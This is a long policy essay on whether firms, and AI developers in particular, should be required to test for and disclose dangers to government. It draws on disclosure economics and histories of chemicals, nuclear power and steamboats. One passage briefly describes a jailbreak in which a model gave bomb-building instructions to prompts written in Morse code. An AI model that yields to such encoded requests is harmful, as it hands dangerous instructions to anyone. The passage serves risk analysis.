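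Under a law that requires the firm to disclose test results but doesn't require it to test, a firm that tests has an 80% chance of getting 100 and a 20% chance of getting nothing. That averages 80, or 70 after paying for the test. The firm gets 80 if it doesn't test, so it doesn't, and the government learns nothing.

If the firm may hide bad results, and outsiders still value a silent firm's product at 80, the firm gets 100 four times out of five if it tests, and 80 otherwise. That averages 96, or 86 after the cost of the test, which is more than the 80 it would get without testing. The firm therefore tests and announces good results, but when the result is bad, it sells the product without telling the government about the danger.

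A law that requires the firm both to test and to disclose leaves it with 70 and gives the government the result either way. The firm ends up with 10 less than if it had not tested, which is the price of the test.

The figure of 86 assumes that outsiders are naive. If they do the same calculation as the firm, they will realise that it is going to test. They also know that it would publish a good result, so they read silence as bad news and pay nothing for the product. If the firm doesn't test, it then earns nothing, because it can't prove that it hasn't tested. Testing earns 70, so the firm tests, and its announcement or silence reveals the result.

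| Rule | Value of testing | Value of not testing | What the firm does | What the government learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose only | 70 | 80 | Does not test | Nothing |
| Silence allowed, outsiders naive | 86 | 80 | Tests and hides bad results | Good news only |
| Duty to test and disclose | 70 | Not permitted | Tests and reports | The result |
| Silence allowed, outsiders suspicious | 70 | 0 | Tests; silence reveals bad results | The result |

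In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found, paradoxically, that in their model a seller fails to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. A law-abiding seller must then report any test results, so its silence means that it hasn't tested rather than that it is hiding bad results.

Suspicion of silent firms does less to force disclosure when some firms can't test. Suppose that a safe product is worth 100, a dangerous one is worth nothing, and one product in five is dangerous. Of 100 firms, 50 can test for 10 and the rest can't test affordably. Of the 50 that test, 40 announce that their products are safe and 10 hide a danger. That leaves 60 silent firms, of which 20 sell dangerous products, 10 knowingly and 10 unknowingly. Outsiders can't tell the silent firms apart, so they value each one's product at about 67. A firm that can test expects 80 + 0.2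 × 67 − 10, or about 83, if it tests and hides a bad result, compared with 67 if it doesn't test. The firms that hide a danger collect 67 for a worthless product, partly at the expense of honest firms that couldn't test. If only 10 firms in 100 were unable to test, a silent firm's product would be worth about 29.

A government could instead require each firm to say whether it has tested. This would expose bad results, because a firm that admits to testing but won't disclose the outcome implies that the outcome was bad. But a product known to be untested would again be worth 80, and the firm would again prefer not to test. The requirement works best on firms that have other reasons to test.

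If we count only what buyers will pay, the test is a waste of money, because the products are worth 80 on average with or without it. But the test can be worthwhile if a dangerous product also harms people who never bought it. A test that keeps dangerous products off the market prevents this harm in one case out of five, so it pays for itself once the harm exceeds 50. A firm that is allowed to hide bad results still sells the dangerous product, so its test doesn't protect these people. Polinsky and Shavell's case for voluntary disclosure rests on the additional good news that reaches consumers. A government assessing severe risks mostly needs the bad news, so their argument gives it less reason to let firms stay silent.

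The government could also pay for the information. Under a duty to disclose, the firm would test if the government gave it slightly more than the 10 that the test costs. A reward for reporting a danger would have to exceed 50, because the firm would collect it only one time in five.

### Law that rewards ignorance

The American legal scholar Wendy Wagner argues that the law has long put chemical manufacturers in the position of the firm that earns 80 by not testing. Her *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) reported that no toxicity research existed for over 80% of the chemicals in commerce, and partly blamed the courts. Someone who sues over a disease that appeared decades after exposure must first produce research that links it to the product. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, and if it doesn't, probably nobody else will and the claim will fail.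 If it does the research and finds a hazard, it has created evidence that plaintiffs can use against it. Courts also don't reliably protect a manufacturer that has tested its products thoroughly.

Her argument reveals a weakness in the asbestos ruling. The Fifth Circuit required manufacturers to test their products, but a court normally enforces such a rule only after a plaintiff has shown that the product caused the disease. Researchers had already studied insulation workers by the time of Borel's case. Victims of a less studied substance lack comparable research, so the manufacturer risks little by neglecting its duty to test.

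Wagner criticizes manufacturers for choosing not to run basic tests they could afford, but she doesn't blame them for every gap. She cites a calculation that an experimenter would need three million exposed animals, and three million more for comparison, to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, and nobody will run that experiment.

Wagner (2004) argues in *Commons Ignorance* that regulation creates similar incentives. A company that volunteers bad news about its pollution is more likely to be fined and restricted than rewarded, and companies with a lot at stake also spend money on discrediting public research. Her remedies include penalties for concealing health and safety information and for stirring up unwarranted controversy about public science. She also proposes standard information requirements, incentives for producing information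 and subsidies for government research. In the example, penalties for concealment would not be enough, because the firm could still earn 80 by not testing. A standard requirement to produce information would remove that option.

Wagner later proposed using competition for the same purpose. Companies selling rival chemicals would argue their case before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which would decide which chemical was environmentally superior. Greenwood (2009), in *Comment on Using Competition-Based Regulation to Bridge the Toxics Data Gap*, replied that few companies would start such a case, because a loss would be a disaster, a draw would waste money, and a company with good data would rather give it to its sales staff. Greenwood, a partner in a Washington law firm, still thought the idea worth trying.

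He also thought Wagner was too pessimistic. Her figure of 75,000 chemicals in commerce comes from a list of substances that may have been on the market at some point since 1978. The EPA estimated that companies were making only about 6,750 organic chemicals in significant volume. One voluntary programme had released more than 8,000 previously unpublished studies to the public, and customers were asking manufacturers for more safety data.

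These figures make the gap look smaller, but they don't refute Wagner's account of incentives, which Greenwood partly accepts. The EPA ordered tests on some chemicals that no company had volunteered to cover, so the voluntary programme had some compulsion behind it. And if many of the 8,000 studies were already in company files, those companies had tested and kept quiet, like the firm that earns 86. A simple duty to disclose deals with that much better than it deals with a failure to test.

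### Lighter penalties for firms that report themselves

Governments can also encourage disclosure by reducing fines for offenders who report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) studied such schemes in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Suppose that inspectors catch one offender in four and the fine is $4 million, so an offender pays $1 million on average. If the government charges those who confess slightly less than $1 million, offenders will confess. Breaking the rule still costs them almost as much as before, so the scheme deters them almost as well. Kaplow and Shavell identify two gains: inspectors don't have to hunt for people who have come forward, and offenders face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

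Offenders in this model know what they have done, but a firm that hasn't tested its product has no findings to report. Leniency would spare a firm some of the fines Wagner describes, but it wouldn't restore the market value of a product found to be dangerous. In the example, the firm loses by testing even though it pays no fine. A government that relies on leniency therefore still has to require the test or pay for it.

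Severe penalties for concealment can also backfire. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes a seller who has a duty to disclose, but whose breaches an investigator only sometimes detects. When a breach is detected, the buyer receives damages. In this model, higher damages or better detection make sellers disclose less often. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a silent seller's product, so sellers with mediocre news find silence more attractive. A fixed fine paid to the state would avoid this effect, because it wouldn't make the product worth more to the buyer.

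Several proposals would extend leniency to AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests reduced penalties or immunity for developers that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exceptions for some serious or bad-faith cases. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also favoured legal protection for companies that disclose risks early. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) identifies more basic obstacles. Confirming a dangerous ability can itself be a crime, for example if it means making a controlled drug that a model has designed. The paper also found no clear office in the US government to receive voluntary reports. Setting up such an office would be cheap compared with the other remedies.

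### Where AI differs from the models

In these models, a test gives a clear answer that others can check. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests can't rule out a given harmful ability in an AI system. One system reliably gave bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, and researchers discovered this only after its release. If the test in the example missed half of the dangerous products, a pass would reduce the chance of danger only from 20% to about 11%, and a firm could truthfully announce that a dangerous product had passed. More trials don't necessarily help. A developer can run three million prompts far more easily than a laboratory can test three million mice, but the results reveal little about attacks that the prompts didn't cover.

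Developers often choose the test as well. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers decide what information to produce. A higher standard for certification could make the results more informative and reduce spending on tests. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) warns that AI companies might design safety evaluations that are too easy to pass, and suggests paying outsiders to develop the evaluations. This would help, but a company that chooses its own testers could still look for lenient ones.

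Grossman argued that sellers can use warranties to signal qualities that nobody can easily check. A car maker can't prove that its cars are well built, but it can promise to pay for breakdowns, and buyers will suspect the quality of cars sold with less than full cover. His argument assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the quality of the product. The chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack also depends on who gets hold of the model, and a warranty to the customer doesn't compensate other people harmed by the attack, such as those who lose their water supply.

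Buyers penalize a firm for staying silent about a danger only if they care about that danger. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), business customers pay more for safer models because unsafe ones cost them money, and competition between those customers generally increases spending on safety. The paper's analysis leaves out catastrophic risk. As Bengio and colleagues note, many AI harms fall on third parties, and companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A buyer who doesn't bear the harm might pay 100 for the product in the example even if he knew it was dangerous. The firm would then lose nothing by staying silent unless a government attached a consequence to silence. A regulator can be as suspicious as Milgrom's decision-maker, but its suspicion gives the firm a reason to disclose only if the regulator can refuse or delay something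 the firm wants.

Dye's problem also arises with AI. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only 4 of 13 companies tested their models for risks before release and reported the results at release. An outsider can't tell from this whether the other nine had tested. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses reviews by evaluators working inside a company, considers publishing only the fact that a review took place. Companies may readily accept this because it reveals no findings, but they could then no longer claim ignorance. Polinsky and Shavell observe that a private auditor can't certify that a firm knows nothing, whereas the state can demand documents and compel testimony under oath.

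Other differences make cooperation easier. Grossman deliberately assumed that the seller would never deal with the buyer again, which gives the seller the strongest temptation to mislead. A frontier developer deals with the same agencies over successive models, so officials who catch it hiding something can be more suspicious the next time it withholds information.

AI companies also find it harder than chemical companies to stay ignorant about their products. A company can sell a solvent for decades without studying whether it causes cancer, but it can hardly sell a model without finding out what the model can do. The transparency index notes that companies publish results on abilities because they help to sell the product. A test of how well a model finds software flaws has commercial value and also provides evidence of risk, so a duty to share the result would discourage few such tests.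 The worry that a duty to disclose will discourage testing is much more serious for tests with no commercial use, such as whether a model would help someone grow a pathogen. A duty to disclose those results should come with a duty to run the tests or with public money to fund them.

If testing is compulsory, someone has to decide which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must test for fire resistance but not for poisonous smoke. A list of compulsory AI tests would have similar gaps, and a developer that tests only to satisfy the law would have no reason to look for dangers the list leaves out.

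## Technologies begun in government laboratories and technologies begun in companies

Officials who choose compulsory tests need to understand the technology themselves. According to a common account, they don't understand AI because companies developed it, whereas they understood earlier strategic technologies because the government had developed those. If so, there are few precedents for what AI developers owe, since the US government has rarely had to learn about such a technology from a company.

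*The AI Grand Bargain*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Buchanan and Collins (2025), draws much the same contrast. Both worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, and Buchanan now advises AI companies, including Anthropic. They write that nuclear power, space travel, personal computing and the internet came from government programmes or depended on large amounts of public money, while companies scaled up AI mostly by themselves. The government therefore has to make urgent decisions about a technology "about which it knows worryingly little". They propose a bargain in which the state would help the companies get electricity, foreign researchers and protection from spies. In return, the companies would help officials understand AI, bring it into the military and intelligence agencies, and expand the safety testing they already do voluntarily.

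This may be good industrial policy, but a bargain is a poor basis for a duty to report danger, because either side may withdraw when the other fails to deliver. Buchanan and Collins complain that the Trump administration gutted energy programmes and announced a $100,000 fee for skilled workers' visas. Read strictly, their bargain would let a developer that could no longer hire foreign engineers keep its test results to itself, which they surely don't intend.

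The historical half of the claim has better support. In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, the economist Ruttan (2006) examined six technologies: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space systems. Military money played a large part in each. The US Army, for example, paid for ENIAC, an early electronic computer completed in 1946, and the first program it ran simulated the ignition of a hydrogen bomb. Ruttan argued that companies have weak incentives to develop radically new technologies, because the gains are hard to capture and few investors will wait ten or twenty years for them. He doubted that companies would produce major new general-purpose technologies without substantial public support.

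Brauer (2007), in his *Review article* on Ruttan's book, objects that Ruttan traced how each technology developed but rarely asked how it might have developed otherwise. Joseph Licklider, who shaped the military's early work on computer networks, published his ideas about people working with computers in 1960, two years before the Defense Department hired him. Semiconductors grew out of civilian research, though the military was the most important early customer. Brauer also doubts that nuclear energy counts as a general-purpose technology, because it supplied only 8% of the energy Americans used.

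Both men accept that the government spent heavily, but that doesn't settle whether officials learned what could go wrong as a result. The history of nuclear energy provides the most evidence on that question.

### Nuclear energy under government ownership

The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which owned all fissionable material (enriched uranium and plutonium) and nearly every plant that could produce it. Contractors who ran the plants had to send it reports and accept frequent inspections. Anyone who passed on secret atomic data with intent to injure the United States risked life in prison or execution.

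The Act also required anyone who invented something useful for making fissionable material or atomic weapons to report it to the AEC without being asked. The inventor had to send a complete description within 60 days, unless a patent application already contained one. This duty depended on the danger of the invention, so it applied even to people who had never received public money. It is an imperfect precedent for AI, because Congress mainly wanted to control weapons and was less concerned with estimating the risk of accidents.

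Congress anticipated Kronman's worry about the geologist who must reveal her discovery. It let the AEC demand reports on stocks of uranium ore, except where reporting would discourage prospecting for new deposits. Before licensing a commercial use, the AEC also had to assess it and report on its social, political, economic and international effects. Congress then had 90 days to consider the report.

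In 1954, fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union in civilian nuclear power led Congress to open the field to companies. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, explain that the new law gave the Atomic Energy Commission three jobs: continuing the weapons programme, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. They conclude that a single agency could not reconcile these jobs.

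At this stage the government knew more than most of the companies it licensed. Ruttan notes that electricity companies did little nuclear research and regarded a reactor as "just another way to boil water". But nobody knew some of the facts a safety assessor needed, such as how radiation would affect the materials in a reactor or how long its steel would last under stress. So although the government had invented the technology, it still needed new evidence from companies. Anyone who wanted to build a reactor had to submit a safety analysis with details of the site, the design and the operating plan. The AEC's staff and a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, both reviewed the analysis.

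### What the commission kept to itself

In 1956 the panel examined a plan by a group of electricity companies for an advanced reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It had too little information to be confident that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The law required the AEC to keep its oversight committee in Congress "fully and currently informed", but the committee learned of the panel's doubts only when a commissioner mentioned them during budget hearings. The AEC then offered the committee a copy of the panel's report on condition of secrecy, and the committee refused. The AEC gave the governor of Michigan nothing, saying it would be "inappropriate to disclose the contents of internal documents". An AI company could give the same reason today. The AEC approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the companies resolve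 the doubts before operating the reactor.

Congress responded in 1957 by making the panel's reports on licence applications public. It attached this reform to a law the industry badly wanted, which added $500 million in government cover for reactor accidents. Private insurers would cover only up to $60 million per reactor, and General Electric had threatened to stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government provided more.

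While considering the insurance law, Congress asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) how bad an accident could be. The AEC responded with *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740, which covered the worst possible accident at a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat. The report estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*), along with 43,000 injuries (Environment & Society Portal, *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*). After polling experts, the AEC put the probability in the range of one in a million per reactor per year, but it admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

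These numbers imply an average of about one death per reactor every 300 years from such accidents. That average depends on a probability that came from a poll. If the true probability were one in 10,000, the average would be one death per reactor every three years.

Opponents of nuclear power quoted WASH-740 constantly, and the AEC wanted to refute it. In 1964 the congressional committee asked for an update. Reactors had grown larger since 1957, so the new estimates were worse, with perhaps 45,000 deaths in a major accident. The AEC tried to make them less alarming with better estimates of the probability of such an accident. One contractor could say only that it was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another method put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion. The highest and lowest estimates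 differed by a factor of about 20 trillion, and the AEC's own regulatory staff considered them useless.

The AEC did not publish the update. People knew it existed, but the agency refused to give it to antinuclear groups or to Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska. It released the document in 1973, after a lawyer for the groups threatened to sue.

By then the AEC had also withheld the results of an experiment. Reactors have emergency systems that flood the core with water if a pipe breaks. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the AEC's test site in Idaho tried such a system on a model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. High steam pressure kept the water from reaching the core, and about 90% of it escaped through the break. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result proved little about whether real systems would fail, but it cast doubt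 on the methods engineers used to predict what would happen in a real reactor. The AEC kept the results from the public, and even from the congressional committee, while it looked for a solution. Walker and Wellock explain the secrecy by noting that the agency was seeking President Nixon's support for a new type of reactor and that opponents were contesting licences for several plants.

The private manufacturers were no more reliable. In 1954 a General Electric manager had told Congress that accidents might happen however careful the industry was, and in 1957 he made the threat over insurance. Around 1970 the AEC and the manufacturers argued about whether a reactor might fail to shut down in an emergency. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, while independent experts in three countries put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. The company had been candid about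 danger when that helped it obtain insurance, but became implausibly confident when such candor might have meant costly changes to its reactors.

Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called General Electric's figure "nonsense". He could do so because the government employed people who knew how reactors fail. Some of them also criticised the AEC. Scientists at its national laboratories shared outsiders' doubts about the emergency cooling rules it issued in 1971. Two other laboratory scientists, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, argued publicly that its radiation limits were far too loose. Most specialists rejected their calculation, but their argument carried extra weight because they worked at a government-funded laboratory.

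The AEC first assigned the study of accident probabilities to a few staff with about $200,000, and they made no progress. In 1972 it commissioned a thorough study, which employed nearly 60 people and cost several million dollars. Several commissioners hoped the new study would supersede WASH-740. One of them, James Ramey, said he would oppose the study if it showed "just one human life" lost.

The draft of August 1974 found that most accidents would have limited consequences. But it put the chance of a core melting at about one in 17,000 per reactor per year, roughly 60 times the one in a million that officials had assumed. With 1,000 reactors, this would mean a meltdown about every 17 years instead of every 1,000. Much of the risk came from small pipe breaks and human error rather than the dramatic failures officials had worried about. The study had serious flaws, and the AEC's successor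 partly rejected it in 1979, but it identified weaknesses that contributed to the Three Mile Island accident that year.

According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), President Ford signed a law on 11 October 1974 that replaced the Atomic Energy Commission with two agencies, one to develop energy and one, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to oversee safety. Congressional staff had considered a similar separation after the Lake Erie dispute but advised against it, mainly because they thought it would be hard to recruit good people for a purely regulatory body. Congress separated the two roles 17 years later, having decided that the conflict of interest in combining them was the worse problem.

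### What ownership gave the government

Government ownership gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) access to records and plants, laboratories full of experts, and the power to refuse a licence or force a reactor to run cooler. An AI testing office that relies on voluntary agreements has much less access, expertise and power. But ownership did not give officials an accurate estimate of the risk. The AEC had worked with reactors for almost three decades before it learned that its usual estimate might be wrong by a factor of 60.

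Government ownership did not make the AEC candid either. The agency had a programme to promote and expected critics to use every unfavourable result, so it concealed bad news for much the same reasons as the silent firms in the economic models. Companies and ministries alike have this motive when they have a stake in a technology's success. The AEC did publish WASH-740 and the awkward draft of 1974, and it never promised that accidents were impossible, but it usually disclosed bad news under pressure from Congress, the courts or rival agencies. Moving AI development into a government laboratory would therefore solve the problem of access but could leave the public, and the rest of the government, just as poorly informed.

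The history of the Defense Department's networks is similar, though it involved less secrecy. Ruttan notes that neither the officials who paid for the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, nor its designers foresaw that people would use it mainly for personal and commercial email. In 1988 a graduate student's program disabled thousands of connected computers, a danger that officials had missed even though they had funded the network. The department funded a centre to coordinate responses to such attacks only after this happened. With the Global Positioning System (GPS), begun in 1973, officials did anticipate one danger, that enemies might use its accurate signals. Because the government owned the satellites, it could act on that danger by deliberately degrading the civilian signal, which it did until 2000.

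### Steamboat boilers

If AI is unusual because it came from companies, the steamboat is a useful comparison, because private owners built the boats and private engineers ran them. According to *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*, exploding steam engines had killed more than 2,000 Americans by 1838.

States tried to regulate steamboats before the federal government did. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes how Alabama required inspections in 1826 and several other states followed. Their laws applied only to travel within each state, which made them nearly useless on rivers that crossed state borders. A state faces a similar difficulty when it regulates an AI model that its residents use over the internet.

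Neither the federal government nor the owners knew why boilers exploded, so asking the owners more questions would not have settled the cause. One popular theory was that the explosions came from hydrogen formed when water touched overheated iron. The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to run experiments. Sinclair (1966), in *Early research at the Franklin Institute*, dates the investigation to 1830–1837. A committee collected letters from people with experience of boilers and ran its own tests. It disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a gradual rise in pressure could burst a boiler violently.

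Congress then passed two laws. The New England Historical Society's *Flashback Photo* links the first, of July 1838, to the explosion of the *Moselle* near Cincinnati that April, which killed 160 people. The law required regular inspections but set no technical standard for a sound boiler. It also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence unless he could show otherwise. This reversed the burden of proof that Wagner blames for the lack of research on chemicals. The law of 1852 went further by creating a federal inspection service, reforming the engineering profession on the western rivers and introducing new safety devices (Bernhardt, 2008, *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*).

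*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* compares steamboat explosions and deaths with the amount of traffic. The 1852 law sharply reduced explosions at first, but the 1838 law did not. Travel had also been getting safer per person per mile from the beginning, so the raw figures overstate the laws' effect. The paper proposes that the government's research and its efforts to spread the results may have improved safety more than regulation did.

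The failure of the 1838 law suggests that liability or inspection alone may not produce good information. An inspector without a standard could learn little from looking at a boiler. The success of the Franklin Institute's experiments is encouraging, but it transfers only partly to AI. The Institute could obtain a boiler and burst it, whereas a government laboratory can't cheaply train its own frontier model, though it can run its own experiments on one that a developer supplies.

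### The transistor, cryptography and genetic engineering

The transistor, an electronic switch that replaced the vacuum tube, came from Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first working one in December 1947. The company kept it secret for about six months, then showed it to military officers in June 1948, about a week before announcing it to the public. Managers worried that the armed forces might try to classify it, but the officers raised no objection.

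This resembles pre-release access, except that the officers were judging the transistor's military value and could study little in a week. The government learned much more as a customer. Ruttan reports that by 1953 the Army Signal Corps was paying for about half of Bell's transistor development. The Corps's own engineers invented a way to avoid soldering components by hand. In 1960, military and related buyers still accounted for almost 80% of semiconductor sales. A customer that large can ask for nearly any information it wants. Governments have no such leverage over AI developers, whose money comes mainly from investors and commercial customers.

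In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a cryptographic method that let two people agree on a secret key over a line that others could overhear. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology soon used related ideas to produce a practical code. Neither group knew that mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had found similar methods a few years earlier and kept them secret.

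The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, feared that open research would help foreign governments protect their messages or break American codes. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. Authors could ignore the agency's advice. One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. Three years earlier the government had briefly placed a secrecy order on his patent application for a cipher device.

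The voluntary scheme let the NSA object but gave it no veto. But researchers were asked to trust objections that the agency often couldn't explain, because the explanation might reveal a secret. A similar problem can arise when an AI developer reports a result and officials know of a threat that makes it more serious. The developer can't judge the full risk unless officials share some of what they know.

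Genetic engineering also began in universities, largely with public money. Ruttan writes that foundations and government agencies paid for almost all the underlying research for more than three decades from the late 1930s. When drug and agricultural companies entered the field in the 1970s, they had to fund university laboratories to learn what was going on. Defence agencies interested in biological weapons also had to rely on scientists in university and health-agency laboratories.

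In 1974 a group of the scientists themselves called for a pause in certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and in 1975 researchers met at Asilomar in California to discuss safeguards. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued rules in 1976. Institutions that took NIH money had to follow the rules or risk losing their grants, but companies doing the same experiments without NIH money did not have to follow them.

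Bills that would have applied the rules to everyone failed in Congress. The NIH then set up a voluntary scheme in which companies could register their projects and submit them for review, with protection for trade secrets. Many companies had reasons to take part, including fear of lawsuits and of stricter laws. But the NIH could not know what an unregistered company was doing, and it had no power under the rules to penalize companies.

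### The cases compared

| Technology | Who paid | Who understood the risks | What developers owed the government | What the government learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Government, then also companies | AEC experts, imperfectly | Reports and inspections from contractors; safety analyses from licence applicants | Much about reactors; the likely causes of meltdowns only in 1974 |
| Internet | Defense Department | Nobody foresaw most of them | Work under contract | How the network operated, but little about its future uses |
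| GPS | Defense Department | Military officials | Work under contract | Enough to limit enemy use of the signal |
| Steamboats | Private owners; the Treasury paid for experiments | Nobody, until the experiments | Nothing under federal safety law before 1838, then inspection | Causes of explosions, from its own research |
| Transistor | AT&T, later also the Army | The showing concerned military value | No specific safety duty; a voluntary showing | A preview in 1948, far more as a customer |
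| Cryptography | Universities, partly with public grants | Intelligence agencies, more than the authors | Voluntary review of papers after 1981 | The contents of papers that authors chose to send |
| Genetic engineering | Public grants and foundations, then companies | Academic scientists, with much uncertainty | Compliance from grant recipients; voluntary registration by companies | More about funded work than about companies' work |

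Officials understood codes better than the academics who published them, but misjudged reactors that their own laboratories had designed. The table therefore doesn't divide neatly into government technologies that officials understood and private ones that they didn't. Seven cases are also too few to support a general law, especially since they are all famous technologies from one country.

Still, in these cases the government learned most when it paid for experiments, bought the product in bulk or could refuse a licence. Under voluntary arrangements, it learned only what developers chose to share. That was probably enough for the transistor, since AT&T had good reason to please the government as a future customer. It was less satisfactory for genetic engineering, where careless companies had the most reason not to take part.

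### Private origin and the strength of the duty

Some people argue that AI's private origin strengthens the duty to cooperate, because the government has no knowledge of its own to rely on. Others argue that it weakens the duty, because a company that took no public money has nothing to repay.

The argument from ignorance is partly right, because a government with no experience of a technology is less able to check its developer's claims. When General Electric offered its odds of one in 400 trillion, the AEC's staff could compare them with experience of real equipment. An agency without reactor engineers would have had to accept or reject the figure blindly. A government that did not develop AI is closer to that position, so it learns less from a developer's written assurance than an agency with its own experience would. For the duty to achieve anything, developers must more often give officials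 access for tests as well as answer their questions, so that officials can gain some of the experience the AEC got from its own reactors. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, warns that companies' internal uses of AI may hinder transparency and create risks that governments find hard to manage, and officials can't gain experience of those uses even as ordinary customers.

A government's ignorance can increase a developer's duty to cooperate, but only up to a point, because some of that ignorance comes from underfunding, as with the AEC's first attempt at the accident study. The Treasury paid for research into the physics of steamboat explosions itself rather than requiring the owners to do it. By the same standard, a developer should provide the model and the facts about its training that only it has, while the government pays for general research into how such systems fail. The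 developer would still owe tests of its own product in proportion to the danger, as the asbestos makers owed tests of theirs.

Repaying public funding is only one ground for a duty to cooperate, so developers who took no public money may still have that duty. A steamboat owner who paid for his own boiler still owed his passengers a sound one. The 1946 Act required reports from private inventors because of what they had discovered, with no exemption for those who had used their own savings. Genetic engineering shows most clearly why funding is the wrong test. If a university and a company on the same street had done an identical experiment with a dangerous bacterium, the NIH rules would have bound only the university, although a leak from either laboratory would have threatened the same neighbours.

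Private funding affects the terms of cooperation. If a government pays for research, it can make the records part of what it buys. A company that has paid for its own research has a better claim to confidentiality, and to payment if officials want something of commercial value for purposes beyond judging the danger. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a similar distinction. It promised just compensation to people whose fissionable material or patents the government took over, although it also required inventors to report relevant inventions. An AI developer could reasonably charge officials for a custom version of its model that they want for their own research, but not for telling them that the model is dangerous.

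### How much AI owes to public research

The premise that AI took no public money is also only partly true. Ruttan notes that the Defense Department's research agency had supported work on artificial intelligence since the early 1960s, though he admits that in the mid-1970s he would have seen little commercial promise in it. Buchanan and Collins add that AI has roots in government-funded work on personal computing and the internet and still benefits from public research. Canadian public money helped sustain research on neural networks, the technique behind today's models, when few companies were interested.

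The private contribution is also large. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most leading language models. Companies and their investors paid for the expensive training of ever larger models. Buchanan and Collins seem right to describe scaling up AI as essentially a private activity.

It is hard to say what fraction of a modern AI model taxpayers have paid for, and knowing the fraction would do little to settle what its developer owes the government. If public research accounted for a quarter of the model's value, nobody would conclude that the developer must report a quarter of the dangers it finds. A bakery that takes orders online also benefits from the ARPANET, but this gives the government no special claim on its records. Much of the research was open to everyone, without conditions, so developers in other countries used it too. It would be odd if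 a French company owed the Pentagon test results because it had read American papers. Developers can repay whatever they owe for this research through taxes, like everyone else.

Public money creates a clearer obligation when it comes with terms, as the AEC's contracts and the NIH's grants did. Governments could also attach terms to the help AI developers want now. An agency that speeds up a data centre's connection to the power grid, or protects a company from foreign spies, could require the company to report dangerous capabilities and give testers access in return.

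A company with its own power plant and security staff could decline government help, just as a privately funded laboratory could ignore the NIH rules on recombinant DNA research. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, required every laboratory in the city doing this research to follow the NIH rules, including those that were privately funded.

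## Reporting records for chemicals and nanomaterials

In 1976, a year before Cambridge's rule for a handful of laboratories, Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which applied to an entire private industry. The Act covers solvents, dyes, plastics, paints and most other industrial chemicals, but not drugs, food or pesticides, which have their own laws. The companies that make these chemicals often hold the only studies of how the chemicals affect rats or workers. The EPA, which enforces the Act, has both ordered and invited companies to share what they know, and has counted the submissions. These counts are among the clearest records of how much companies tell a government, and under what conditions.

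### What the Act required

Under the Act's opening policy statement, in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, developing information on a chemical's effects "should be the responsibility of those who manufacture" and process it. This is level 4 cooperation, which means producing new evidence. Under the same policy, officials should not create unnecessary economic barriers to innovation. But the policy statement does not oblige any particular company to run a test, and the Act's operative provisions required much less than level 4 cooperation.

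Section 8(e) imposes a level 2 duty, to report what is already known. A company that obtains information reasonably supporting the conclusion that its chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment must tell the EPA immediately. *Toxic Substances* (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016), a history by retired EPA officials, traces this duty to the concern that manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers, as with vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

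EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that information can be reportable without proving that a risk exists. The more serious the effect, the less weight a company should give to whether anyone has been exposed to the chemical. If an animal study finds a significant increase in tumours, the company shouldn't dismiss the result because the chemical is still in development and it believes nobody is exposed. The duty to report can therefore begin long before a product goes on sale.

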